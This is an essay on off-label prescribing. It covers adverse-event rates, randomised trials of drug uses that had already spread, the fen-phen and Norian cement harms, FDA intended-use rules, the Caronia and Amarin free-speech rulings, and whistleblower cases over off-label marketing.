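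Blankart and Lichtenberg studied general health rather than side effects. They compared Americans by the share of their prescriptions that matched an approved use, adjusting for 477 medical conditions. People whose prescriptions were all on-label were 3.4 percentage points less likely to report a limitation in their activities than people with none on-label, and their health spending was about 11% lower. Off-label drugs may have left people in worse health, or people in worse health may have run out of approved options, and the survey cannot show which came first. Blankart and Lichtenberg describe the results as correlations "rather than causal effects", but they go further in their conclusion, writing that patients often use drugs that are unlikely to help them.

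### From leakage to an overall rate of harm

The Quebec figures can show how leakage, the share of use outside the label, affects the average patient. Let q be leakage, r_in the rate of adverse events inside the label, and r_out the rate outside it. The overall rate r is then a weighted average:

r = (1 − q) × r_in + q × r_out

With q = 0.118, r_in = 12.5 and r_out = 19.7:

r = (0.882 × 12.5) + (0.118 × 19.7) ≈ 11.0 + 2.3 ≈ 13.3 events per 10,000 person-months

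Off-label use contributes 2.3 of the 13.3, so about 17% of the events come from about 12% of the prescriptions.

This calculation uses the off-label share of prescriptions for q, but the rates are per month of treatment, so q should be the off-label share of treatment time. In the thesis data, off-label use made up 11.8% of prescriptions but only 9.9% of follow-up time, because patients stayed on off-label drugs for an average of 14.5 months, compared with 17.6 months for on-label drugs. This is why the published overall rate is 13.2, slightly below the formula's 13.3. The true off-label share of events was 14.9%, and counting prescriptions instead of time overstates it by two or three percentage points.

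At this level of off-label use, the overall rate is close to the on-label rate. If every off-label prescription in Quebec had carried the on-label risk, the overall rate would have fallen from 13.2 to 12.5, about 5%. Removing the extra risk from only the poorly supported uses would have achieved almost all of that reduction.

The result is very different for a product with high leakage. Suppose a drug had the same two rates but 85% of its use was off-label, which is about the lowest estimate for trazodone. Its overall rate would be 18.6, and 90% of its adverse events would occur in uses that the regulator had never reviewed. The rate of 12.5 for approved uses would be accurate, but it would be a poor guide to the risk for most of the drug's users.

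The formula also treats r_out, the rate outside the label, as fixed, but it is an average over very different uses. If a rule stops the safest off-label uses and leaves the others, leakage falls but r_out rises. The formula ignores severity as well, so a headache and a death each count as one event.

### Trials of uses that had already spread

A randomised trial removes the main weakness of the Quebec study. It assigns the drug at random, so sicker or harder-to-treat patients end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Researchers have run such trials on several off-label uses that doctors had already adopted, with very mixed results.

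The RECOVERY trial, which began in British hospitals in March 2020, tested several existing drugs against COVID-19. One was hydroxychloroquine, which doctors use for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Prescriptions for it jumped that spring because of laboratory results and small, weak studies, and the FDA authorised emergency use in some hospital patients. Another was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduces inflammation. Opinion on steroids was divided, and according to *Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at first advised against them because of experience with earlier coronaviruses.

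Hydroxychloroquine did not help. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the patients given it had died, compared with 25.0% of those given usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA revoked the drug's emergency authorisation in June 2020.

Eleven days after announcing that result, the investigators reported that dexamethasone saved lives. They had randomly assigned 2,104 patients to the drug and 4,321 to usual care alone, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. *Dexamethasone in the Treatment of COVID-19* reports that among patients on mechanical ventilators, 29.3% of those given dexamethasone died, compared with 41.4% of those given usual care alone. The drug therefore prevented roughly one death for every eight ventilated patients treated. For patients receiving oxygen without a ventilator, it cut the risk of death by 18%, according to *Dexamethasone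 for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort*.

Patients who did not need oxygen got no benefit from dexamethasone. In that group, 17.8% of those given the drug died, compared with 14.0% of those on usual care. The difference might be due to chance, but it points towards harm. Whether dexamethasone works for COVID-19 therefore depends on whether the patient needs oxygen, and a doctor who gave it to every patient would have exposed some of them to its risks without any benefit.

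RECOVERY had no placebo, and doctors knew which drug each patient was receiving. This matters less when the outcome is death than it would for pain or fatigue, because recording a death takes little judgment. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* describes how European regulators issued a positive opinion on dexamethasone for COVID-19 after assessing the data from this one trial.

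Injecting bevacizumab (Avastin) into the eye is an example of an off-label use that turned out well. The FDA approved the drug in 2004 for advanced bowel cancer. It blocks the growth of blood vessels, and eye doctors soon began injecting tiny amounts into the eyes of people with wet macular degeneration, in which leaking vessels destroy central vision. In 2006 the FDA approved a related drug, ranibizumab (Lucentis), for that disease. A dose of ranibizumab cost about $2,000 and a dose of bevacizumab about $50, and Genentech, which made both, had little commercial reason to seek approval for bevacizumab as an eye treatment.

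The US National Eye Institute therefore paid for a direct comparison. The Comparison of Age-related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials (CATT) randomly assigned about 1,200 patients to bevacizumab or ranibizumab, given either monthly or as needed. After a year of monthly injections, patients on bevacizumab could read an average of 8.0 more letters on an eye chart than at the start, and patients on ranibizumab 8.5 more. The investigators had set five letters as the smallest difference that would matter, so they counted the two drugs as equivalent.

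CATT's results on safety were less clear. Serious medical problems outside the eye, most of which led to a hospital stay, affected 24% of patients on bevacizumab and 19% of those on ranibizumab. Many were types of problem that doctors had not previously linked to the drug, and a trial large enough to measure eyesight well may be too small to settle whether the two drugs differ in safety. A 2014 Cochrane review pooled nine trials with more than 3,600 patients and found no clear difference between the drugs in deaths or serious adverse events.

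Recombinant factor VIIa, a clotting protein, had worse results. The US approved it in 1999 for people with haemophilia whose bodies reject the usual treatment. Doctors reasoned that it might also stop bleeding after injuries, heart surgery or a brain haemorrhage. By 2008, 97% of its use in American hospitals was off-label.

In 2011, Yank and colleagues reviewed the evidence on five of these uses, covering 16 randomised trials as well as observational studies. They found no sign that the drug reduced deaths in any of the five. In heart surgery it increased the share of patients with dangerous blood clots by about five percentage points, and in patients with brain haemorrhage it raised the risk of clots in the arteries. After major injuries it did not clearly increase clots, and it may have prevented some lung failure. The doctors were right that the protein promotes clotting, but it did so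 in places where a clot can cause a heart attack or stroke.

We can't estimate from these trials what proportion of off-label uses help or harm patients, because researchers and funders chose uses that were common, expensive or disputed, not a representative sample. The trials do show that a use's popularity among doctors is weak evidence that it works. Hydroxychloroquine, bevacizumab and factor VIIa all spread quickly, each with a plausible biological argument behind it, but only bevacizumab worked about as well as doctors had hoped.

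### Fen-phen and Norian bone cement

For most off-label uses nobody runs a large trial, and the first warning may come when a doctor notices something odd in a few patients. The dangers of fen-phen came to light this way. Gupta (2012), in *Studying the Issue of Off-label Prescribing in Primary Care*, uses fen-phen as his example of the serious harm off-label use can do.

Fen-phen was a combination of two appetite suppressants, fenfluramine and phentermine. The FDA had approved each separately for short-term treatment of obesity, but never the combination. After a small trial published in 1992 suggested that the combination helped people keep weight off, doctors began prescribing it for months or years at a time. In 1996 Americans filled more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs.

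In 1997 doctors at the Mayo Clinic and a hospital in North Dakota described 24 women who had taken fen-phen for an average of about a year. None had a history of heart disease, but all now had leaking heart valves with an unusual appearance, and five had already needed surgery. The report had no comparison group and could not show how many other users were affected. It was still persuasive because this kind of valve damage is rare in otherwise healthy women and resembled damage from other drugs and tumours that act on serotonin, as fenfluramine does. Fenfluramine left the US market that September.

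Jick and colleagues later used British medical records to compare about 9,800 people who had taken appetite suppressants with a similar number of obese people who had not. They found 11 new cases of valve disease, all in people who had taken fenfluramine or its close relative dexfenfluramine, and none in people who had taken only phentermine. The risk was about five times higher after four months or more of use than after a shorter course.

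Doctors would therefore have prevented much of the damage if they had kept to the short-term limit on fenfluramine's label. But dexfenfluramine, which the FDA had approved in 1996 for longer treatment, also damaged heart valves, so patients who took it as labeled were at risk too. The FDA had not caught the problem before approval because the trials had not included checks for valve damage.

In 2020 the FDA approved fenfluramine again, this time for seizures in Dravet syndrome, a severe form of childhood epilepsy. The agency judged that the benefit of controlling the seizures outweighs the danger to heart valves. Because of that danger, the drug's REMS requires regular heart scans.

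The Norian bone cement case involved fewer patients and much clearer misconduct by the company. Synthes, a surgical device maker, and its subsidiary Norian sold a calcium phosphate cement that the FDA had cleared for filling gaps in bone. The companies wanted to sell it for repairing collapsed vertebrae, a common injury in older people. The label for one version, Norian XR, warned against that use.

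According to federal prosecutors, the companies had already found in pilot studies that the cement caused human blood to clot in a test tube, and that in a pig the clots lodged in the lungs. The companies nevertheless trained surgeons to use the cement in the spine and collected results from them, without the FDA's permission for a clinical trial. Three patients died on the operating table. After the third death, in January 2004, the companies stopped promoting this use but did not recall the product, and they gave false information to the FDA inspectors investigating them.

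Norian and Synthes pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid about $23 million in fines. Four Synthes executives also pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and in 2011 judges sent them to prison for five to nine months. The charges concerned the unauthorised trials and the shipping of a misbranded device. Prosecutors did not charge anyone with causing the deaths.

Three deaths cannot give a death rate without the total number of operations, and some elderly patients die in spinal surgery whatever materials the surgeon uses. The laboratory results and the timing together make the cement a likely cause, since the patients collapsed soon after surgeons injected it. A large cohort study would add little to this evidence. One designed like the Quebec study would have missed the deaths, because that study recorded harm only when a family doctor stopped a prescription. Even if a study included them, three deaths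 would barely change an average over thousands of off-label uses.

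## Statutes and court rulings: what the FDA may restrict

The Synthes executives went to prison because their company shipped a misbranded device, a cement that federal law still left surgeons free to use in the spine. A company's right to ship a drug or device depends on the use it intends for the product, which prosecutors usually prove from what its staff told doctors. Companies have argued that the First Amendment protects those statements when they are true.

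### From a sales pitch to a misbranded drug

No section of the federal drug statute forbids off-label promotion in so many words. The government reaches it by combining several provisions, which the majority set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a ruling from the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Suppose a company's sales representative tells a doctor that gabapentin works for hot flashes:

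1. The pitch is evidence that the company intends the drug for hot flashes, which makes hot flashes an intended use.
2. The label must have "adequate directions for use", meaning directions with which a layperson could use the drug safely for the purposes the company intends. Gabapentin's label has none for hot flashes.
3. A drug that lacks those directions is misbranded, and anyone who ships a misbranded drug across state lines commits a crime.

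The company cannot fix this by adding a paragraph on hot flashes to the label, because the FDA must first approve the new indication. In *Caronia*, the government argued that no directions could be adequate for an off-label use.

The same pitch can support a second charge. If a seller intends a drug for a new use, the drug is an unapproved new drug for that use. A device intended for a new use is "adulterated", which here means only that it lacks the required approval.

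Misbranding is a misdemeanour, or a felony punishable by up to three years in prison if the defendant acted fraudulently. Companies have paid much larger sums under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who causes a false claim for government payment.

### How the FDA works out what a seller intends

Since 1906, intended use has helped define which products American drug law covers. The FDA's *Public Health Interests and First Amendment Considerations Related to Manufacturer Communications* (2017), a memorandum on free speech and unapproved uses, gives the example of charcoal, which is a fuel when sold for barbecues and a drug when sold as an emergency treatment for poisoning.

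Two nearly identical regulations in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 201.128 for drugs and section 801.4 for devices, cover the evidence of a seller's intent. Both refer to *objective intent*, the purpose that outward evidence indicates, regardless of what the seller claims to have intended. This evidence includes advertising, conversations with doctors, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances in which the company sells it.

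The FDA revised both regulations in 2021, and its explanation in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal, includes many examples. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense labelled "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs. Another seller offered unlabelled balloons of laughing gas in the car park at a rock concert. Making a stent in a size suited to a different use from the one the company names also creates evidence against the company. A written disclaimer therefore gives a seller little protection if the product and its customers indicate a different use.

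Some commenters objected that counting design as evidence would discourage companies from making products with several possible uses. The FDA disagreed and gave device software as an example. If a company locks one function and leaves it out of its application, the agency may not review that function, but the company must obtain any clearance the function needs before unlocking it. The developer of a narrowly assured AI system would want a similar arrangement, in which it locks untested functions and gets a new review before unlocking any of them.

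### When the company merely knows

Companies often know that doctors use their products off-label, as makers of gabapentin almost certainly do. This knowledge used to create a legal risk. Under wording that dated from 1952, a manufacturer that knew patients were receiving its drug for an off-label use had to provide adequate labelling for that use. Read literally, this required the company to seek approval for any off-label use that became popular, or stop selling the drug.

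The FDA proposed deleting that sentence in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a final rule with a test based on the "totality of the evidence", but industry groups petitioned against the test, the agency postponed it, and it never took effect. Under the rule that took effect in September 2021, a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that clinicians are prescribing or using the product for that use. The device rule still had this wording in July 2026, according to *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR, a continuously updated edition of the regulations.

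The word "solely" limits this protection. Commenters asked the FDA to remove it, but the agency refused, so knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a free-market legal group, points out. The FDA explains in the Federal Register that a company could send doctors extra safety warnings about an off-label use without the agency holding this against it. But repeated sales visits to doctors whose patients fall outside the approved group may add to the case against the company, even if the representatives discuss only the approved use. The protection also applies only to products that already have a lawful medical use, so it would not have helped the shop in Duluth.

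The Washington Legal Foundation objected to the whole approach, arguing in *In re FDA Amendments to Intended Uses Regulations* that the FDA can now treat almost any statement by a manufacturer about its product as implicit promotion. The complaint has some force, because the FDA refused to limit the evidence to promotional conduct and insists on judging each case on its facts. But the agency has also published guidance on many kinds of communication that it does not intend to treat as evidence of a new use. It says that one of those communications, combined with a manufacturer's knowledge of off-label use, would not be enough to establish a new intended use without other evidence.

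Under these rules, a company that knows off-label use of its product is growing does not have to seek approval for the new uses, as long as it does nothing to encourage them. The rules deter the company from causing off-label use but give it no reason to reduce off-label use that doctors start on their own.

### Journal articles and prescribing records

American courts give advertising and other commercial speech less protection than political speech. Since 1980 they have judged most limits on it by a four-part test from the Supreme Court case *Central Hudson*. Commercial speech is protected only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. To restrict protected commercial speech, the government must show that its interest is substantial, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that the restriction is no more extensive than necessary.

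Off-label promotion fits this test awkwardly because it involves two activities, one lawful and one not. A doctor may prescribe gabapentin for hot flashes, but a company may not sell it for that use. Much of the argument over the past three decades has been about which activity the salesperson's speech concerns.

In the 1990s the FDA limited when companies could give doctors articles and textbook chapters on off-label uses, or influence medical courses that discussed them. The Washington Legal Foundation brought the first major challenge to such restrictions. In 1998 a federal judge in Washington held that a scientific article becomes commercial speech when a company hands it out to increase sales, but that the FDA's restrictions went further than necessary. Congress had meanwhile passed a law that let companies distribute such articles on certain conditions, and in 1999 the judge held that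 law unconstitutional too.

The government appealed the foundation's victory, arguing that the law and the FDA's guidance on medical courses only created a *safe harbour*, a description of conduct that the agency would not use against a company. It said neither one independently banned any speech. The appeals court agreed in 2000 that this left nothing to decide, and vacated the rulings and injunctions insofar as they declared the law and the guidance unconstitutional. When a commenter on the 2021 rule cited the injunction, the FDA explained that it no longer existed.

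*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gave drug companies a much stronger precedent, although the case was not about off-label use. The companies buy records of what each doctor prescribes and use them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred them from using the records for marketing but still let researchers and others obtain them. The Supreme Court struck down the law, holding that speech in aid of pharmaceutical marketing is protected expression and that Vermont had singled out one message, marketing, from one kind of speaker, drug manufacturers.

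The Court said such a law faces "heightened" scrutiny, but it did not settle how strict that scrutiny should be, because Vermont's law failed even the *Central Hudson* test. Some commenters on the 2021 rule argued that *Sorrell* and later cases had replaced that test with a much stricter one. The FDA responded in the Federal Register by citing several appeals courts that have continued to apply *Central Hudson* to commercial speech. *Sorrell* still posed a problem for the FDA, because a professor may recommend gabapentin for hot flashes to a room of doctors, but the drug's manufacturer may not.

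### The Xyrem salesman

Alfred Caronia sold the drug Xyrem for Orphan Medical. Its active ingredient is GHB, a powerful sedative that criminals have used in sexual assaults. In 2002 the FDA approved Xyrem for people with narcolepsy who have cataplexy, attacks of muscle weakness or paralysis. In November 2005 it also approved the drug for excessive daytime sleepiness in people with narcolepsy. The label carried the FDA's most serious type of warning, and a single pharmacy in Missouri distributed the drug nationwide, to help identify patients who had side effects. These controls were tight for a prescription drug, but they did not stop anyone from promoting it for other conditions.

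Orphan's sales staff were not allowed to answer questions about off-label uses and had to send those questions to the company on a form. In October 2005 Caronia met a doctor who was secretly working with federal investigators. In their recorded conversation, Caronia mentioned insomnia, fibromyalgia, restless legs, Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, and called Xyrem "a very safe drug". He also suggested diagnosis codes the doctor could use for insurance. A week later he introduced the doctor to Peter Gleason, a physician whom Orphan paid to speak about Xyrem. Gleason said he had given the drug to patients under thirteen.

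Orphan and Gleason pleaded guilty. Caronia went to trial, and in 2008 a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce but acquitted him of the misbranding itself. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and a $25 fee.

In December 2012 the Second Circuit overturned the conviction by two votes to one. The government argued on appeal that it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of what Orphan intended Xyrem for. The majority concluded from the trial record that the government had prosecuted Caronia for his speech. Prosecutors had brought up his off-label promotion more than forty times in their closing arguments without once describing it as evidence of intent, and the trial judge had told jurors that sales representatives may not promote unapproved uses.

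The majority then applied the *Central Hudson* test. It treated the relevant activity as off-label use, which is lawful, and accepted that the government has a substantial interest in drug safety and in the approval process. But it held that a ban on promotion does not directly advance that interest, because doctors may still prescribe off-label and everyone except the manufacturer may still recommend it. The ban could also keep useful information from doctors.

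The ban failed the last part of the test because the majority thought the government had other options. The government could require warnings and disclaimers, sort off-label uses into tiers by safety, or make companies list every use they intend when they first apply for approval. It could also cap the number of off-label prescriptions or prohibit a particular off-label use. The government called these alternatives unworkable but gave the court no evidence.

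The last two options would interfere with medical practice far more than a limit on sales talk does, and the FDA has no general power to impose either one. Still, the reasoning creates a problem for any system that restricts sellers but not users. If a use is lawful, the government will struggle to justify banning truthful talk about it, so it may have to restrict the use first.

Judge Livingston dissented, arguing that the law has always let prosecutors use a person's words to prove intent, and that drug law depends on this. A hardware store may sell turpentine, but not in bottles labeled as healing every sore. In her view, the majority had called into question "the very foundations of our century-old system of drug regulation".

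I think Livingston identified the most serious problem with the ruling, which is that it shifts the burden of proof from the company to the government. To get a use approved, a company must show that its drug works for that use. The majority would still let the government punish false promotion, but the government would have to prove that the claim is false or misleading. Many off-label uses have little good evidence either way, so whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose.

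Prosecutors kept considerable power over off-label promotion after *Caronia*. The court left the misbranding law in place but read it as not covering truthful promotion of a lawful off-label use, so they could still prosecute false promotion. They had never argued that Caronia's claims were false, though "a very safe drug" was an obvious one to challenge. The court also assumed, without deciding, that the government may use promotion as evidence of intended use if it does so properly.

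The majority asked whether, under that approach, the company would commit a crime by filling an order from a doctor who reveals, when placing it, that he prescribes Xyrem off-label. Under the 2021 rule, it would not if the company's knowledge were the only evidence.

### Amarin and the rulings since

In 2015 the drug company Amarin used *Caronia* to win protection in advance. It made Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that the FDA had approved for people with very high triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. A trial showed that Vascepa also lowered triglycerides in people on statins whose levels were high but less extreme. The FDA declined to approve that use because it doubted that lowering triglycerides in these patients would prevent heart attacks. Amarin sued in New York for the right to tell doctors about the results anyway.

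The judge granted a preliminary injunction. He held that Amarin could make truthful and non-misleading statements about the unapproved use, and that the government could not base a misbranding case on them. But he examined the company's proposed statements and disclaimers one by one, and warned that a fair statement could become misleading as new studies appeared. The two sides settled in 2016, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In 2019, after a much larger trial, the FDA approved Vascepa to reduce cardiovascular risk in certain patients.

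The judge in *Amarin* went further than *Caronia*, reading it as ruling out the use of truthful promotion even as evidence of intent. But the FDA points out in the Federal Register that the Second Circuit, which decided *Caronia*, later wrote in a 2016 footnote that the decision had left open the government's ability to prove misbranding by using promotional speech as evidence of intended use. The FDA also cites decisions from other courts that allow speech as evidence of intended use, including a 2019 appeals ruling about e-cigarettes.

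*United States v. Facteau* concerned two executives of Acclarent, a device company. The FDA had cleared Acclarent's sinus spacer for use with saline, but the government argued that the company intended it to deliver a steroid. A jury convicted both men of misdemeanours, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld the convictions and rejected their free-speech argument. The evidence included the spacer's design, so the case depended less on sales talk than *United States v. Caronia* did.

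The outcome of a prosecution therefore depends partly on how prosecutors present the case. They can still use off-label promotion as evidence of what a company intended, most safely alongside other evidence such as design, training or internal plans. A case based only on truthful promotion would be risky, especially in New York.

### The FDA's reply

The FDA gave its fullest answer in the January 2017 memorandum. Its main argument is that requiring companies to prove a use before promoting it encourages research. Once a company has a drug on the market for one use, it has much less reason to pay for trials of a second. The requirement gives it a reason, because if companies could promote untested uses, most of the commercial reward for testing them would disappear. The FDA doubts that anyone else has the motive and money to run those trials.

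The memorandum also lists harms that led Congress to require review before sale. In 1937, when no law required companies to test drugs for safety, about 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. Before the device law of 1976, serious defects in pacemakers led to 34 recalls covering 23,000 units. The agency infers that punishing false claims afterwards is inadequate, because by then patients have already taken the product. It also cites the Quebec study of side effects as evidence that unapproved uses carry extra risk.

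In the memorandum, the FDA also acknowledges that information about an off-label use can help a doctor whose patient has no approved treatment left or belongs to a group that companies have never studied. The agency examined the alternatives that the *Caronia* majority had proposed and others from commentators. It concluded that many would serve one or more of its aims, but that none would serve all of those aims as well as the existing system does.

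Industry was unpersuaded. Kellie Combs, a lawyer who had testified at an FDA hearing for a coalition of thirteen drug and device manufacturers, argued that the agency had given too little weight to the growing body of case law (Combs 2017). Commenters on the 2021 rule added that the First Amendment also protects listeners, and that this matters particularly for doctors, who are trained to judge scientific claims.

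The argument about research is the FDA's strongest, because it holds even if most off-label uses are harmless. It also explains why the law restrains the company and not the professor, since only the company would otherwise pay for trials. But the incentive to run trials seems weak in practice, as companies still seldom apply to add a use to the label after decades of restrictions on promotion. The survey by Chen and colleagues weakens the industry's argument that doctors are expert listeners, because it showed that doctors often do not know which uses the FDA has approved.

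### What a company may send to doctors

In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance on how companies may give doctors scientific information about unapproved uses of approved or cleared products. It covers reprints of journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, textbooks and similar reference works, and presentations that a company prepares from a published article and sends with it. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to use the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use.

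The underlying study must be scientifically sound, and the company should give doctors the information they need to judge its strengths and weaknesses. The company should also state prominently that the FDA has not approved the use, supply the approved labelling, and disclose known safety problems. It should keep the material separate from its advertising and avoid sales techniques such as celebrity endorsements and emotional appeals. The guidance covers communications to health care providers, so it does not protect advertising an off-label use to patients.

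The FDA now tolerates much of what the Washington Legal Foundation sued to allow in the 1990s. A company can send a cardiologist a report on a sound trial of an off-label use, with the right disclosures, but it takes a legal risk if its sales representative then uses the trial to urge the cardiologist to prescribe the drug for that use.

Guidance protects companies less than a regulation or a court order would. A commenter on the 2021 rule asked the FDA to turn its safe harbours into binding regulations, because guidance does not bind the Justice Department, which brings the prosecutions. The FDA declined, saying the request was outside the rule's scope and could delay the rule.

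### Banning one use of a device

The *Caronia* majority suggested that the government could prohibit an off-label use if the use worried it enough. Congress has occasionally done so. Its law on human growth hormone makes it a crime to knowingly distribute the hormone for any human use except a treatment, authorised by the government and ordered by a doctor, for a disease or other recognised medical condition. Prosecutors can rely on the seller's knowledge of the use, without evidence of a promotional claim. Federal law also forbids certain unapproved uses of drugs in animals.

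In March 2020, the FDA tried to ban one use of a device on its own authority. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Massachusetts for people with developmental and behavioural disabilities, used devices that give electric shocks to the skin to stop residents from hurting themselves or attacking others. The FDA found that shocks given for this purpose posed an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury, including burns and psychological trauma, and that no change to the label could correct it. It banned the devices only for self-injury and aggression, so similar devices for other purposes, such as quitting smoking, stayed legal.

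The school and relatives of its residents challenged the ban, and in July 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington struck it down by two votes to one. Both sides agreed that Congress had given the FDA power to ban a dangerous device completely. But section 396, the 1997 provision on the practice of medicine, covers any legally marketed device. Because the shock devices were still on the market for other purposes, the majority held that banning one use interfered with medical practice in a way the statute did not allow. On this reading, the FDA could either ban a device entirely or leave doctors free to choose how to use it.

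Congress reversed that result in December 2022 by amending the law to let the FDA ban a device for one or more intended uses. A device banned for certain uses is not "legally marketed" for them, so section 396 no longer protects clinicians who want to use it in those ways. The amendment applies only to devices and does not let the FDA ban one use of an approved drug. Congress did not ban the shock devices itself, so the FDA had to restart its effort to ban them.

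The FDA needed explicit authority from Congress to control even this one use directly. It also had to find a serious risk specific to that use, and it still has to issue a separate regulation for each device and purpose. It first proposed banning the shock devices for self-injury and aggression in April 2016, and proposed the ban again under the new law in March 2024.

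## Whistleblower complaints and settlements: how companies promoted off-label use

Companies have paid billions of dollars over off-label promotion, much of it under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. The Act penalises false claims for government payment and lets a private citizen sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In the drug cases, most of the whistleblowers who sued worked in sales.

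### From a sales visit to a false claim

A drug company doesn't usually bill the government for a prescription, so a whistleblower has to connect the company's marketing to a claim that someone else submitted. With gabapentin, the steps might be:

1. A sales representative persuades a doctor to prescribe the drug for bipolar disorder.
2. The doctor prescribes it to a patient on Medicaid, the federal and state insurance programme for people on low incomes.
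3. A pharmacy fills the prescription and asks Medicaid to pay.
4. Medicaid does not cover gabapentin for bipolar disorder, so the claim is false, although the pharmacist may have no idea why the doctor prescribed it.

The whistleblower must also show that the company acted knowingly, that its conduct caused the claim, and that the falsehood was *material*, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

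Step 4 is often the hardest to prove, because Medicaid and Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, pay for many off-label uses. They cover outpatient drugs for a "medically accepted indication", which is a use that either the FDA has approved or certain compendia support. One of those compendia is Drugdex, which Radley and colleagues used to grade the evidence in the 2001 survey. If a company promotes an off-label use that Drugdex supports, it may be misbranding its drug, but Medicaid may still have to pay the pharmacy for the prescription.

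### David Franklin and Neurontin

The first major test of this theory involved Neurontin, a brand of gabapentin. In the mid-1990s Parke-Davis owned the drug, which was approved only as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Executives at the parent company, Warner-Lambert, thought this use would bring in too little money.

Parke-Davis hired David Franklin, a microbiologist, as a medical liaison in the spring of 1996. Companies present liaisons to doctors as scientific experts, but Franklin concluded that his real job was to sell Neurontin for uses with little or no evidence behind them, such as migraine, bipolar disorder and attention deficit disorder. When he brought up a report that the drug had made a child's attention deficit disorder worse, his supervisor dismissed it. Franklin later said a supervisor also threatened to harm his career if he kept objecting. He left after four months and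 filed his complaint that August.

Franklin alleged that the company rewarded doctors for prescribing Neurontin with cash, expensive meals and stays at luxury resorts. He also alleged that it hired marketing firms to write articles about the drug's new uses, then paid doctors to sign them as authors. Researchers who later studied the company's internal documents described other methods, including using medical courses and advisory boards to spread recommendations. They also described a *seeding trial*, a study whose main purpose is to get the participating doctors used to prescribing the drug.

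The complaint stayed under seal for three years while the Justice Department decided whether to take over the case. The department declined in 1999, and Franklin went ahead without it. Warner-Lambert argued that a sales conversation was too remote from a pharmacy's Medicaid claim to make the company liable. It also argued that Franklin had to show that the company's staff had lied to doctors, since some off-label promotion is truthful.

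Judge Patti Saris rejected both arguments in August 2003, when she refused to end the case before trial. She held that Medicaid claims were a foreseeable result of the marketing, and that the company would be liable if Franklin proved that the promotion had caused claims for uses Medicaid did not cover. The promotion did not have to be false, because the false statement was in the claim for payment. This gave whistleblowers a way around the free-speech defence, though no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

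The parties settled in May 2004 for $430 million. Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to two felony counts of misbranding and paid a $240 million criminal fine. Another $83.6 million went to the federal government in civil damages and $106.4 million to the states. Franklin received about $24.6 million, or 29.5% of the federal civil payment. Pfizer, which had bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, agreed to run a compliance programme, but researchers later found that the prosecution had not deterred off-label use of Neurontin.

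### What whistleblowers said companies did

*Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert, 2011) gives the best overview of how companies promoted off-label use. It examines whistleblower complaints against drug companies in federal cases that the Justice Department joined between January 1996 and October 2010. Forty-one complaints, from 18 cases, alleged off-label marketing. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were sales or accounting managers, and five were doctors who did not work for the companies.

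Two of the researchers independently read a fifth of the complaints and agreed on a set of categories. One of them then coded all the complaints, so nobody independently checked most of the coding.

The complaints described three ways of expanding a drug's market, and many companies allegedly used more than one. In 35 of the 41 complaints, the company promoted the drug for a different disease. The FDA first approved modafinil for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, for example, but Cephalon allegedly promoted it for sleepiness in general. In 22 complaints, the company promoted the drug for roughly the same disease, but for a milder form or a different group of patients. Medicis allegedly promoted an antifungal gel for nappy rash in babies, although the FDA had approved it only for patients over ten. In 14 complaints, the company promoted a different dosing schedule, usually a higher dose that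 would sell more of the drug.

The table lists the most common marketing practices, along with a few rarer ones.

| Alleged practice | Complaints (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Gifts, fees or other financial incentives for doctors | 35 |
| False or one-sided presentation of the evidence | 31 |
| Internal meetings to plan or teach off-label marketing | 27 |
| Efforts to conceal the marketing | 25 |
| Influence over doctors' continuing education courses | 22 |
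| Influence over journal articles, including ghostwriting | 20 |
| Advice to doctors on getting insurers to pay | 18 |
| Bonuses or other incentives for the company's own staff | 15 |
| Encouraging doctors to falsify billing codes | 11 |
| Finding suitable patients through a doctor's office or pharmacy | 10 |
| Recruiting doctors into trials in order to encourage off-label use | 8 |
| Free samples | 8 |

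Some companies allegedly built off-label use into their sales targets. One whistleblower reported quotas that representatives could not meet from the approved use alone, because the disease the drug was approved to treat was too rare. Another said that when an insurer required patients to try a competitor's drug first, representatives told doctors to write prescriptions for both drugs at once, so that the patient could ignore the competitor's.

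Many of these companies had written policies against off-label promotion. In 16 complaints, whistleblowers described warnings from company lawyers as a sham, and said staff understood them as a way for the company to deny responsibility later. One company allegedly labeled papers about off-label uses "do not detail," which tells sales representatives not to discuss them with doctors, but designed the labels to peel off easily. A written ban is therefore weak evidence that a company discourages a use, particularly if its sales targets depend on that use.

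All of this comes from allegations. None of the 41 complaints had gone through a full trial, and most of the internal documents that might have confirmed them were still confidential. The whistleblowers also stood to gain money if their cases succeeded. But the Justice Department had investigated each case and thought it strong enough to join, and 16 of the 18 cases had ended in settlements by the time of the analysis.

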